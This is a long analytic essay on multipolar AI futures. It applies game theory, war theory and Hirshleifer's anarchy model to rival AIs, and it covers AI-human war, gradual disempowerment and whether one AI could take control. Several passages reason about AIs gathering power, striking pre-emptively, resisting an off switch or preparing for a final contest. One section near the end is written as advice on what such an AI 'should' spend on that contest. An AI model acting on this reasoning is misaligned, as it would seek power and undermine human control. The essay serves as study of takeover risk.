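Legal authority could erode differently, because it depends on others continuing to accept it, much as money does. Rival AIs might obey human courts even if no court could force them to, because they need a neutral way to settle disputes. But they would have less reason to do so if they built a faster system that all of them trusted. People might also keep the formal right to make decisions while relying on AIs to draft laws, assess evidence and carry out orders. An official who can't tell whether an AI's advice is sound may find it hard to reject.

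People can keep rewarding AIs for longest if the AIs want something that only people can give, such as human approval. An AI that wants computing power can get it from any agent that has some to spare. As AIs came to own more of the world's resources, they could increasingly outbid people for each other's help.

### Serving people and cooperating with other AIs

If people act mainly through AIs, they need those AIs to serve them and to work well together. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood analyse these two requirements in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, using a model where each person, called a principal, has one AI agent. Only the agents act, but both principals and agents have preferences about the outcome.

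In one example, two self-driving cars can each take a motorway or a beach road. Each car values the motorway at 6 and the beach road at 2 if it has the road to itself. If both take the motorway, congestion reduces its value to 3 each, and if both take the beach road, its value falls to 0. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both get 3, though they would average 4 if they took different roads. This is a failure of cooperation. If a passenger wanted to see the beach, taking the motorway would also be a failure of control, in which an agent doesn't act as its principal would wish.

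AIs can fail to cooperate even when their principals control them perfectly. Sourbut and colleagues measure the principals' loss as the gap between the best average payoff they could get and the one they do get, divided by the range between the average if everyone got their worst outcome and the average if everyone got their favourite. In the data centre shared by the chess AI and the pi AI, if each AI faithfully serves an owner whose payoffs match its own, both AIs grab, and each owner gets 1 when each could have had 3. The range runs from 0 to 5, so the loss is (3 − 1)/5, or 40%.

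Sourbut and colleagues prove that this loss can be arbitrarily close to 100%, even when each agent wants exactly what its principal wants, makes no mistakes, and the game has only one equilibrium. For example, suppose each side gets 99 if both AIs hold back and 1 if both grab, while an AI that grabs alone gets 100 and leaves the other with 0. Each AI does better by grabbing whatever the other does, so both grab. Both principals end up with 1 instead of 99 because their agents served them individually and couldn't cooperate.

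Cooperation without control can be just as bad, since the agents may work together to get what they want at their principals' expense. If the agents are both faithful and perfectly cooperative, the model guarantees only that no principal could do better without another doing worse, so the agents may still give some principals too much weight.

Suppose one plan gives Ann 10 and Bob 0, and another gives each of them 6. Ann's agent shares her preferences but scores them on a scale ten times larger, while Bob's agent uses his own scale. If the agents choose the plan with the highest total, they count the first plan as 100 and the second as 66, so they choose the first. Ann and Bob together get 10 instead of 12. Both agents rank the plans as their principals do, but adding their scores favours Ann. In a negotiation between AIs, a stronger agent could similarly skew the outcome towards its principal.

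Sourbut and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the principals' loss by adding up the effects of misaligned agents, agents' mistakes, poor cooperation and unequal weighting. In simulations of small random games, principals did better as the agents became more aligned or more capable, both individually and as a group. Alignment mattered more than capability, probably because coordination is easy when a game has only about ten outcomes.

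The model leaves out bargaining power that people might still have, because its principals can't switch off an agent, pay it more or make a deal with somebody else's agent. Its measure of success also includes only the welfare of people who have an agent. Two pricing AIs that served their owners perfectly, cooperated perfectly and charged customers far too much would be a success by this measure, because the customers aren't principals.

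Drexler's barriers to collusion could also prevent useful cooperation. Two AIs that can't communicate will struggle to share a data centre, let alone stop a third AI from taking it over. People could let AIs negotiate with each other and have separate AIs, with different designs and no share in the deal, check the results. Those auditors would have to remain independent of the negotiators, and people would have to keep enough power to act on the auditors' findings.

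## How can rivalry make AIs seek more power?

Institutions and allies can restrain a powerful AI, but rivals can push AIs to gather more power than any of them would want in a safer world. One cause is fear of what others might do to them, which can lead AIs to arm or attack. Another is selection, in which competition weeds out AIs that gain little influence. Fear requires AIs to think ahead about each other, but selection could work even on AIs that never think about power.

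### The security dilemma

Suppose the chess AI and the pi AI have divided their data centre peacefully, and each wants only to keep its half. The chess AI installs software that can disable intruders. The same software could disable the pi AI, so the pi AI installs some too, and the chess AI now faces a danger that didn't exist before. Political scientists call this a security dilemma. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) describes how a state's efforts to make itself safer can make another state less safe, even if the first state doesn't want that. The dilemma arises under anarchy, which in this field means that no authority can enforce agreements. If the two AIs could bind themselves to use the software only for defence, neither would need to worry about the other's.

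The security dilemma gives an AI a reason to want power even if its final goal requires very little. Realists, who explain the behaviour of states mainly by how power is distributed among them, disagree about how much power to seek. Waltz, a defensive realist, expected states to seek only enough power to be secure, because seeking much more provokes others to balance against them. John Mearsheimer, an offensive realist, argues that a state can never be sure what others intend or how much power it will need later. He concludes that the safest position is to be far stronger than everyone else, and that great powers will take any worthwhile chance to gain power.

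Both can be right about the same AI, depending on how much computing power it has. Imagine an AI with 30% of the world's computing power and a 10% chance that some rival destroys it. Growing to 50% would reduce that chance to 2%, but would also create a 20% chance that its rivals unite and destroy it. Its chance of survival would fall from 90% to about 78%, so it would be safer staying at 30%. At 70%, however, even a united attack might fail, which would leave only the 2% danger. The AI would then be safest with as much power as possible, provided it could get from 30% to 70% before its rivals reacted. States usually need years to grow that much, but an AI that could quickly take over other computers might need far less time, which would make Mearsheimer's advice more tempting.

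### Why rational rivals might fight

Fear explains why rivals arm themselves, but Fearon argues that it doesn't explain why they fight. War uses up resources, so there should be a deal that both sides prefer to war. Suppose A and B could fight over a resource worth 1. A has a 60% chance of winning, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. War is then worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, so both do better with any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. A convincing explanation of war has to show what stops them from agreeing on such a division.

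One of Fearon's two main explanations for war is that each side has private information about its strength or resolve, and a reason to misrepresent it. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) describes the resulting trade-off, in which a more generous offer is more likely to prevent war but leaves less for the side that makes it.

Suppose the pi AI must make the chess AI a single offer, and a fight would destroy a fifth of what they are dividing. The chess AI is equally likely to be strong, with a 70% chance of winning, or weak, with a 30% chance. A strong chess AI will accept no less than 0.56 (70% of the 0.8 left after a fight), and a weak one will accept 0.24. Offering 0.56 guarantees peace and leaves the pi AI with 0.44. If the pi AI offers 0.24, it keeps 0.76 if the chess AI is weak and gets an expected 0.24 from war if the chess AI is strong, for an average of 0.5. The pi AI therefore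 makes the low offer and accepts a 50% chance of war.

A strong chess AI can't convince a rival of its strength by announcing it, because a weak one would announce the same thing. Revealing proof may also be dangerous. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff estimated even odds if Japan attacked at once. Fearon points out that Japan couldn't correct the Russians' mistake by explaining its war plans, because revealing the plans might have made them fail. Similarly, an AI that has found a flaw in a rival's software can't prove it without giving the rival a chance to fix the flaw.

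Fearon's other answer is a commitment problem, in which a mutually beneficial deal fails because a party would later have reason to break it. His example is two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most prefer to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of future dealings doesn't restrain them, because a dead victim can't retaliate.

The size of the advantage from striking first determines whether peace is possible. Two equal AIs might dispute a resource worth 1, with each losing 0.1 if they fight. If the attacker wins 70% of the time, a surprise attack is worth 0.6. Each AI would then need at least 0.6 to keep the peace, and there isn't enough for both. If the attacker wins only 55% of the time, an attack is worth 0.45, and an even split would satisfy them both. Fearon doubts that this problem alone has caused many wars, since even in 1914 European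 leaders had been living in peace with the same military technology. He thinks a first-strike advantage more often raises the risk of war by leaving fewer deals that both sides would keep.

Some prizes also seem impossible to share, such as a throne or, perhaps, control of the first superintelligence. Fearon finds this a less convincing explanation for war, because rivals can usually compensate the loser or draw lots. Powell argues that such cases are really commitment problems, since the loser of the draw may refuse to accept the result. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that private information and, especially, commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war over advanced AI.

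### A rival that is growing stronger

Fearon thinks preventive war matters more in practice than first-strike advantages. In a preventive war, a declining power attacks before its rival grows too strong. His model has no final period and discounts the future, but a simpler version without discounting is enough to show the mechanism.

Suppose A and B divide something worth 1 in each of ten periods. If they fight, the winner takes everything from then on, and fighting reduces B's total payoff by 1. B has a 50% chance of winning in period one. After that, A will be stronger, and B's chance will drop to 20%.

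| B's options | Calculation | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| Fight in period one | 0.5 × 10 − 1 | 4 |
| Keep the peace, period one | The most A can give | 1 |
| Keep the peace, periods two to ten | What war would give B by then: 0.2 × 9 − 1 | 0.8 |
| Keep the peace, all ten periods | 1 + 0.8 | 1.8 |

B therefore fights, although neither side wants war for its own sake. If war also reduces A's payoff by 1, each side can expect 4 from fighting, whereas an even split of all ten periods would give each 5. A would promise such a split to avoid the war, but B knows that once A is stronger, A will have no reason to leave B more than B could then get by fighting.

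Fearon stresses that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, so B may attack even if it does not expect A to. Better information would not prevent the attack, because in this example both sides already know each other's strength and motives.

Whether war breaks out depends heavily on how fast the change happens. If B's chance fell from 50% to 20% in nine equal steps, A could prevent war by giving B 0.8 in period one and gradually less after that, because B would always get at least as much from peace as from fighting. Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power underlie all three of the commitment problems that Fearon describes: preventive wars, first strikes, and disputes over things that are themselves a source of power. Power could shift very rapidly between competing AIs if one of them made a breakthrough in improving itself.

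The growing side also has a reason to limit its growth. In the example, B would keep the peace if its chance of winning never fell below about 44%. At 45%, A could give B 4.05 in total and keep 5.95, well above the 4 it could expect from war. Fearon compares this to the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. Fear of attack can therefore make an AI seek less power, but only if its rivals can verify that it has stopped growing.

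An armed peace may also become too expensive to maintain. Powell notes that a state may prefer to fight if deterring an enemy forever would cost more than trying to eliminate it. Suppose two equal AIs each earn 50 units a year and spend 20 of them on defence, which leaves 30. A war would destroy a fifth of their combined income, leaving the winner with 80 units a year and no rival to guard against. At even odds, each AI's expected income from war is 40 a year, so both would rather fight. If defence took only 5 units, peace would leave each with 45, and neither would attack. Spending on defence can thus make an AI more willing to attempt a takeover, even if neither side is growing.

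History gives some support to these arguments. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. But Fearon finds it hard to argue that preventive motives alone caused the First World War. He thinks they made Germany more willing to risk a war that also had other causes.

### War between AIs and people

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies these ideas to AIs that have roughly human-level power, can reason strategically, and have goals that conflict with ours. He doesn't assume they would have a government. They could begin with strikes, pool money for their own protection, or fight a guerrilla war inside an existing state.

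He expects AIs and people to disagree about who would win a war between them. Test scores are a poor guide to the outcome, the two sides have never fought before, and AIs may behave unpredictably in new situations. Many people may also refuse to believe that an AI could be a serious opponent. Anyone who thinks humanity is certain to win will see little reason to offer AIs anything.

Power shifts could be even more dangerous. AI developers have found that models improve fairly predictably with more data and computing power, so people can expect AIs to become harder to defeat. Some abilities may appear suddenly, and AIs may increasingly improve themselves. People would then, like B, have a reason to fight early, and AIs that foresaw this would have a reason to strike first.

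Goldstein also worries about agreements that change the balance of power. If AIs accept an off switch, they become weaker, and people may use their stronger position to demand more. If people allow AIs to improve themselves, the AIs may become stronger and demand more in turn. He sees no obvious compromise, but Fearon's analysis suggests one. Such disputes lead to war only if even the smallest possible concession causes a sudden, large change in strength. An off switch may be all or nothing, but people could increase an AI's computing power a little at a time and stop if it broke the agreement.

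If a war started, it might be hard to limit. Goldstein models the choice between limited and total war as a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side should hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do so.

Human enemies can often reach this level of confidence without talking, because some limits, such as a river or a ban on nuclear weapons, are obvious to both sides. The economist Thomas Schelling called these focal points. They usually work because both sides have something similar to lose. But AIs might have no civilians, cities or territory, and their data centres might be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests creating similarities between AIs and humans, for instance by separating civilian from military AIs or giving AIs their own territory.

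A war between two AIs could be easier to prevent in some respects. They might understand each other's abilities better than people would, and both would have data centres they wanted to protect. But if both could improve themselves, power might shift between them much faster than it ever has between states.

### Are AIs enough like states?

The realist argument depends on anarchy, but AIs that work for companies today are subject to human law, and their owners can retrain them or switch them off. The argument becomes relevant only if AIs become independent enough that no court or owner can reliably stop them.

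AIs would have ways out of the security dilemma that states lack. Two AIs might learn each other's intentions by inspecting each other's code, bind themselves to a treaty, or merge their goals. An AI with hidden backups might survive a surprise attack and retaliate, so its rivals would gain less from striking first. Any of these could make an AI satisfied with less power.

Other differences make AIs more dangerous than states. Distance helps keep states at peace because they find it harder to use force far from home. Goldstein notes that distance may not limit conflict with AIs in this way, since an attack over the internet can be as strong on another continent as next door. The analogy with states may therefore lead us to overestimate or underestimate the danger, and we can't determine which from the outcomes of past wars.

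Goldstein also proposes more trade, as he does in his work with Salib. Suppose trade gives B an extra 0.4 in each of the ten periods as long as there is peace. Even if A later claimed everything they are dividing, B would get 1 from the first period and 4 from trade. This total of 5 is more than the 4 B could get by fighting, so B keeps the peace.

But this works only if A can't take the gains from trade as well. If A could give B no more than 1 in period one, and could raise its prices until B was no better off than after a war, peace would still be worth 1.8 to B, and B would still attack. Trade protects the peace best when the weaker side supplies something the stronger side can't easily replace, because the weaker side can then insist on a fair price.

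### Selection without fear

Some AI safety researchers argue that competition would favour influence-seeking AIs even if no AI thought about its rivals. Natural selection can happen without genes, as long as individuals differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AIs can meet all three conditions, because companies customise them differently, build new versions from old ones, and copy whatever succeeds.

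Suppose most companies instruct their AIs not to break the law, while a few instruct theirs only to avoid getting caught. The less scrupulous AIs can do everything the law-abiding ones can, and can also break the law when that helps them. If they start with 1% of the market and grow 10% faster than the others in each generation, they will have more than half of it after 49 generations. A new generation might take a company months to build today, but far less time if AIs designed their successors.

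Selection can also produce behaviour that resembles self-preservation. A company will hesitate to switch off an AI that runs its payroll, deals with its suppliers and stores its records. AIs that become deeply involved in a business therefore tend to last longer, whether or not they value their own survival. An AI that gains money or influence for its owner is similarly likely to attract more users.

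This argument avoids Thorstad's objection to counting possible goals, because selection would give a reason to expect real AIs to differ from a random sample. But it doesn't show that the AIs favoured by selection would want to rule the world, since an AI could spread widely by being good at bookkeeping.

People also do much of the selecting. Breeders have made many dogs friendlier than wolves, and customers and regulators could likewise favour AIs that are honest and easy to control. Suppose unscrupulous AIs would grow 10% faster per generation than honest ones if nobody caught them, but each one that is caught loses 80% of its business. They would still grow about 6% faster on average if 5% were caught, but about 3% more slowly if 15% were. In this example, honest AIs grow faster on average once the chance of getting caught exceeds about 11%.

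However, customers can reward only the trustworthiness they can observe. If they prefer AIs that sound honest, they may end up with AIs that flatter them and leave out inconvenient facts. Regulators may also be slow to act when a dangerous AI brings their country more wealth or military strength. Selection for trustworthiness is therefore strongest where outsiders can detect harm, customers can easily switch to another AI, and a company can't gain by moving to a country with weaker rules.

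### Processes that continue whoever takes part

Removing one badly behaved AI may achieve little if competition rewards another for taking its place. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Critch (2021) calls this kind of process a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning that it tends to continue despite interference and doesn't depend on which agents perform each step. A harmless example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead the way, and anyone who wanders off will probably catch up.

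Critch's main example is a fictional "production web". Companies begin to use AI managers, and those that don't automate fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other, until they can mine, build and sell without human workers. People enjoy cheap goods for a while. By the time they realise the companies' goals endanger them, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies eventually use up or destroy resources that people need to survive, such as farmland and drinking water.

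In another version, companies automate engineers before managers. In a third, banks automate along with everyone else instead of being bypassed. Every version ends the same way because companies that produce faster keep displacing slower ones. Aligning or shutting down a single company's AI would not be enough to prevent this. Critch therefore recommends reducing competitive pressure as well as making individual AIs safer. He also notes that some robust processes are beneficial. For instance, companies might compete to offer better ways of regulating AI.

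It isn't obvious why AIs that served their owners well would let this happen, since the owners also need air and food. Perhaps each company's board stops checking its AI's decisions because the delays lose business. The boards might all prefer that everyone slowed down, but none wants to do so alone, as in the prisoner's dilemma in the data centre.

This pressure is stronger the more a company loses by looking after people. Suppose a company that reinvests all its profits grows by 10% a year. A rival that starts at the same size but spends 1% of its profits on human welfare grows by 9.9%. After 50 years the rival is only about 5% smaller, so competition would hardly threaten it. But if needing human approval slowed a company's growth to 5% a year, a rival growing at 10% would be ten times larger after 50 years. A rich automated economy may therefore be able to afford to preserve what people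 need, but it may not be able to afford to keep them involved in every decision.

The pressure would be much stronger in the hyper-competitive world that Miller and colleagues imagine, where even a slight disadvantage is fatal. In most real markets, a slightly less efficient company can survive because customers differ. War is closer to the hyper-competitive case, since a small delay can decide a battle.

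### Losing power without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control permanently even if no group of AIs coordinated to seize it. Economies and governments now serve people partly because they depend on them. Workers receive about 60% of US national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can all refuse to cooperate.

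If AIs did most of the work that people do now, companies and governments would have less incentive to serve people's interests. Companies that insisted on human oversight could lose business to those that didn't, and countries could fall behind rivals that gave AIs more authority over their armies and economies. A government that taxed AI companies instead of workers might also care less about what its citizens wanted. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue, which often depend less on public support.

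Trying to solve one problem could make another worse. For example, a government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on the government for money, and it would no longer depend on them for taxes. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. People might stay rich but have little say in what happened, or they might eventually be unable to afford land and energy that AIs could use more profitably.

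Companies and governments might hand over authority to AIs simply because AIs made better decisions. Assessing AIs only for dangerous ambitions would miss this problem. However, people who still owned the AI companies could direct some of the profits towards human needs. Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership could keep people wealthy, but doubt that people could oversee an economy too fast and complex for them to understand.

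Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down. People who lost jobs or influence could organise, strike, vote for restrictions or refuse to use AI. Technology makes new choices possible, but people still decide whether to adopt it. Different countries might also decide differently, so the world may not follow a single path.

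This is a reasonable criticism of any prediction that people would passively accept losing power, but it is weaker against the more modest claim that they might resist and fail. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether governments, markets and culture could keep each other in check, and explain how each might instead weaken the others. Resistance would probably be most effective early on, while strikes and elections still mattered, because a strike would achieve little once nobody needed the strikers' work.

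Jedlička also argues that people may react to what they expect AI to do, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a healthy bank. If people came to believe that they were gradually losing control, they would be like B in the ten-period example, still fairly strong but expecting to become weaker. They might use their remaining strength to demand limits on AI while those limits could still work. But AIs that expected people to turn against them would then have a reason to seek power, even if they had no use for it before.

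## Would a world of many AIs last, or end with one in control?

What an AI should do today depends partly on how it expects the rivalry to turn out. If it expects several AIs to coexist indefinitely, it needs enough power to be safe and to bargain, and can use the rest for its final goal. If it expects one AI to end up in control, nearly everything it could achieve depends on who wins, so it has reason to prepare long before anyone attacks.

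Even a small chance of such a contest may be enough to make preparing for it worthwhile. Suppose an AI could spend 10 units of resources on an advantage that is useless in ordinary times but would raise its chance of winning a final contest by two percentage points. If victory is worth 10,000 units to the AI, the advantage is worth 200 units when the contest is certain and 20 when the chance of a contest is 10%. The AI should spend the 10 units if it thinks that chance is above 5%. An AI with strongly diminishing returns to resources would care much less about the advantage, because 10,000 units might be worth hardly more to it than 100.

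Patience helped to sustain cooperation in the data centre, but it can also lead rivals to fight instead of settling, as Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007) discuss in a survey of the economics of conflict. Take again the two equal AIs in an armed peace, each with 30 of its 50 units a year left after defence. Suppose a war would leave both with nothing for a year, after which the winner would get 100 units a year and need no defence. With a discount factor of γ, peace is worth 30/(1 − γ) to each AI and war at even odds is worth 50γ/(1 − γ), so war is better when γ is above 0.6. A less patient AI would accept the armed peace because the reward for winning comes too late.

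### Hirshleifer's model of anarchy

In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, the economist Hirshleifer (1995) asked when anarchy, meaning rivals with no authority above them, can last. Hirshleifer's examples include international struggles over resources, gang warfare in Chicago under Prohibition, gold miners defending their claims in California, and male elephant seals fighting over females. Anarchy like this is a form of order, not chaos, but it can last only in some environments.

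In his model, each side divides its resources between production and fighting, and the fighting determines how they share the resources they are competing for. If there are two sides, side one's share is

F1^m / (F1^m + F2^m)

F1 and F2 are the two sides' fighting efforts, and m measures how strongly each side's share depends on its relative effort. A side that fights twice as hard as the other gets only slightly more than half if m is low, but nearly everything if m is high.

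Some of the resources that a side wins go into its next round of fighting, so m determines whether a small lead shrinks or grows. The last column of the table is based on a 55:45 starting split, with both sides always devoting the same fraction of their resources to fighting.

| m | Share of a side that makes twice the effort | Leader's share after four rounds, starting from 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 50.3% |
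| 1 | 67% | 55% |
| 2 | 80% | 96% |
| 3 | 89% | Almost 100% |

Hirshleifer's first condition for a lasting balance is therefore a low enough m, here below 1. Extra fighting effort must have strongly diminishing returns, so that the side that is ahead gains less and less from its lead.

His other condition is that every side earns more than it needs to survive. Suppose N equal AIs compete for 100 units, and each chooses what fraction of its resources to spend on fighting to maximise its own long-run income. Each AI then ends up with an income of 100(1 − m)/(N − m) after fighting. With ten AIs, that is about 5.3 units each if m is 0.5, but only 1.1 if m is 0.9. If an AI needs 2 units to keep its hardware running, all ten can survive in the first case and at most five in the second. AIs also spend a larger share of their resources on fighting when they have more rivals. When m is 0.5, each spends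 a third if there are two AIs and 47% if there are ten.

If either condition fails, anarchy may give way to a hierarchy, in which one side rules the others, or to what Hirshleifer calls "amorphy", in which nobody holds on to resources. For example, fish in the open sea don't defend territories, because their food moves around too much to be worth guarding. Something similar could happen to AIs if computers were so easy to hack that no AI could keep one for long. They would use whatever they could seize that day and have little reason to build anything.

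A stable balance can also be very unequal. Suppose one of two AIs gets twice as much fighting strength from each unit of resources it spends on fighting, and both spend the same fraction of their resources this way. Their shares of the total resources settle at a ratio of 2:1 when m is 0.5. When m is 0.8, the ratio is 16:1, so the stronger AI holds 94% of the total. This is still anarchy, but for the weaker AI it might not be very different from living under a singleton.

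In the model, the loser of a round keeps something to fight with in the next. If we instead read the formula as the chance of winning everything, each contest eliminates a player, and repeated contests would eventually leave one AI whatever the value of m. Hirshleifer's conditions are therefore most useful for conflicts over shares, such as a long struggle for computing power, and less useful for a single strike that could disable every rival.

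### What would make superior strength more decisive?

Nobody has measured m for conflicts between advanced AIs, but several features of AI would plausibly raise or lower it.

Self-improvement could have the largest effect. An AI that spends extra resources on better algorithms as well as hardware may more than double its strength when its resources double. Suppose m is 0.7, but strength is proportional to resources to the power of 1.5. A lead in resources then behaves as if m were 0.7 × 1.5, or 1.05, so it grows. If improvements are harder to find and the power is only 1.2, the effective m is 0.84, so the lead shrinks and the balance holds. Whether anarchy is stable could therefore depend on how quickly an AI runs out of ways to improve itself.

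The ability to copy itself could help one AI take control, but it could also help its rivals survive. Human armies and companies become harder to manage as they grow, partly because their members want different things, and this limits how much a larger side gains from its size. An AI made up of a million copies with the same goal might avoid most of that loss, which would raise m. But hidden backups would make its victories less decisive, because a defeated AI could restart from a copy that nobody found.

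The balance between attack and defence on computer networks is harder to assess. According to *Open-weight models*, a page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, a model called GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release. Attacks this cheap make defence harder, but anyone can download GLM 5.3, and it is weaker than the leading models. If weak AIs can also damage strong ones, superior effort counts for less, and m might be low even though everyone suffers a lot of damage. A kind of attack that only the most capable AI could carry out or stop would raise m.

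Secrecy would make a breakthrough more decisive by letting an AI hide it until rivals had no time to respond. It could also protect the weaker side, because an attacker can't destroy a data centre it doesn't know about. A rival that steals an AI's methods, however, reduces the difference between F1 and F2, so even a very high m has little advantage to magnify.

### Bostrom's routes from many AIs to one

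In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that a multipolar world might not stay multipolar. One way this could change is through a second technological transition. The first powerful machine minds might be emulations, which are detailed software copies of human brains, and many groups might have them at about the same time. If one group later built a much more capable designed AI, it could gain the decisive strategic advantage that nobody gained in the first transition. Each such transition gives someone another chance to pull ahead.

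A group of AI copies might also gain control by outgrowing its competitors. Large organisations suffer when their members pursue their own interests, and Bostrom expected groups of copies with shared goals to have much less of this problem. Such a group could keep getting more efficient as it grew past the size at which a human company would become unmanageable. Alternatively, the copies might serve a government as officials and soldiers who would never rebel.

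The AIs might also unite by agreement. A treaty could save them the resources they would otherwise spend on arms and wars, and stop a wasteful race to settle space. The usual obstacles are that the parties may cheat or fail to agree on how to divide the gains. Bostrom thought that advanced AI could help prevent cheating, for instance if the parties jointly built an enforcer whose design they could all inspect. An enforcer strong enough to stop any of them would make the world a singleton.

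A merger would go further, because the AIs would become a single agent with a combined goal. If two equal AIs fought a war that destroyed a fifth of everything, each could expect 40% of the original resources. If they merged and gave both goals equal weight, each goal would get 50%.

A peaceful ending doesn't remove the reason to gather power beforehand. Suppose the two AIs expect to divide everything according to their strength when negotiations start. By raising its chance of winning a war from 50% to 60%, an AI could raise its share by a tenth of all resources, so it would spend up to that much on weapons it never meant to use. If both did this, they would still split everything evenly, and the resources spent on weapons would be wasted. They could avoid the waste by basing the shares on their strength at a past date. But an AI that had grown stronger since then would object, and it would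 have the power to press for a larger share.

### The case for lasting plurality

The economist Robin Hanson has long doubted that one AI would take over. In a 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought that a single self-improving AI might rapidly outgrow the rest of the world, Hanson argued that progress mostly consists of many small innovations made in many places. Companies sell their innovations, copy each other's and fail to keep secrets, so a project that tried to do everything itself would fall behind one that traded. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy that no single mind controls, although power in it is very unequal. Huge numbers of brain emulations, copied from relatively few people, compete there for work.

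This argument is weaker if AIs do most of the research. A company that can run a million AI researchers doesn't need to buy as many ideas from outsiders, and it can keep their discoveries on its own servers. Emulations may also be a poor guide, because they would inherit human goals and limits, whereas designed AIs could share one goal and be much easier to improve. These objections do less to weaken Hanson's point about leaks, because a secret can still leak when machines discover it.

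In an essay on AI monotheism and polytheism, Millidge reaches a similar conclusion by asking what an aspiring singleton would have to achieve. First, the time it takes to double its capability would have to be much shorter than its lead over its rivals. Earlier theorists imagined an AI that would meet this condition easily because it thought at the speed of a computer processor, which performs billions of operations a second. Today's models produce at most a few thousand tokens (pieces of words) a second, and training a successor commonly takes three to six months. An AI with a three-month lead might finish only one round of improvement before its rivals caught up.

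An AI that had pulled ahead of its rivals would still have to turn its intelligence into control before they caught up. Winning elections or cornering a market would probably take too long. A cyberattack that deleted the rivals' models or planted subtle errors in their code would be quicker, but the defenders would have AIs that were nearly as capable. Millidge suspects that a fully self-improved superintelligence would be very good at such attacks, but leaves open how well defences would hold.

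Even without a sudden breakthrough, the leading AI might grow a little faster each year until nobody could resist it. Millidge compares this to strategy games in which a larger empire earns more, builds more and conquers more. In these games, the leading player almost always wins against computer opponents, but human opponents notice what is happening and unite against the leader.

How much time rivals have to act together against a leader depends on the rate of growth. Say the leader has a strength of 12 and grows by 50% a year, while two rivals have 10 each and grow by 40%. Together the rivals are stronger than the leader for a little over seven years. If the same growth took a month instead of a year, they would have about seven months to notice the danger, agree on a plan and carry it out.

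Such coalitions don't always form, and those that do may break up after they win. A single state dominated China for roughly 72% of the time since 221 BCE, so rival powers there often failed to contain the strongest. Millidge's evidence that self-improvement has diminishing returns is also circumstantial, as Millidge acknowledges. It relies partly on scaling laws, which describe how much a model improves with more data and computing power, but these may not hold for an AI that invents new methods. AIs that learned continually, or that improved the software around a model without retraining it, could also complete a round of improvement much faster than today's companies.

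Safety precautions that stop a hostile AI from disabling its rivals would also stop a friendly AI from disabling hostile ones. They make a world of many AIs more likely to last, whether or not that world is safer.

Expansion into space could preserve a world of many AIs or leave one in control. Millidge thinks an AI that had settled a distant region would be very hard to dislodge, so AIs that spread out early could remain independent permanently. But if one AI could stop the others from launching probes for long enough, it would get almost all of the universe, even if its rivals survived on Earth. An AI that cares about distant resources therefore has reason to prepare for a contest over launches, even if it expects the balance of power on Earth to last.

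### How closely matched are the leading systems?

By late 2026 several developers had models of similar ability. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first in mid-November (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second with about 62 points, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 60. Positions can change quickly. Three weeks earlier, Google's best model had scored 50 and the leader 58 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

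The next group consists mostly of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures their lag from the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. The lag at release has varied but persisted. It was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

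Other measurements mostly give a gap of several months. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. But the gap depends heavily on the choice of test. When Artificial Analysis replaced several of the tests in its index in October, the gap between the best closed and open-weight models grew from 3 points to 12. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones, but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance.

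These figures all describe released models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Since an AI preparing a takeover would be most dangerous before its developer released it, the gap between released models could seriously understate the leader's advantage, or overstate it if the runner-up has an unreleased model of its own.

### What is a three-month lead worth?

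How much a lead in months matters depends on how fast AIs improve. The length of task that the best closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, Mozilla's figure of 4.4 months for the lag of open models means that the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. If the length doubled every month, the same lag would mean tasks about 21 times as long.

We can combine this with Hirshleifer's formula. For the table, we assume that two AIs have equal resources, that fighting strength is proportional to capability, and that one AI is three months ahead.

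| Time for capability to double | Leader's advantage | Leader's share if m is 0.5 | Leader's share if m is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 52% | 63% |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 56% | 83% |
| 1 month | 8 times | 74% | 99.8% |

A three-month lead could leave the second AI with almost nothing if growth is fast, but it hardly matters if growth is slow, unless superior strength is very decisive. These doubling times are for overall strength in a conflict, which may grow much faster or slower than test scores.

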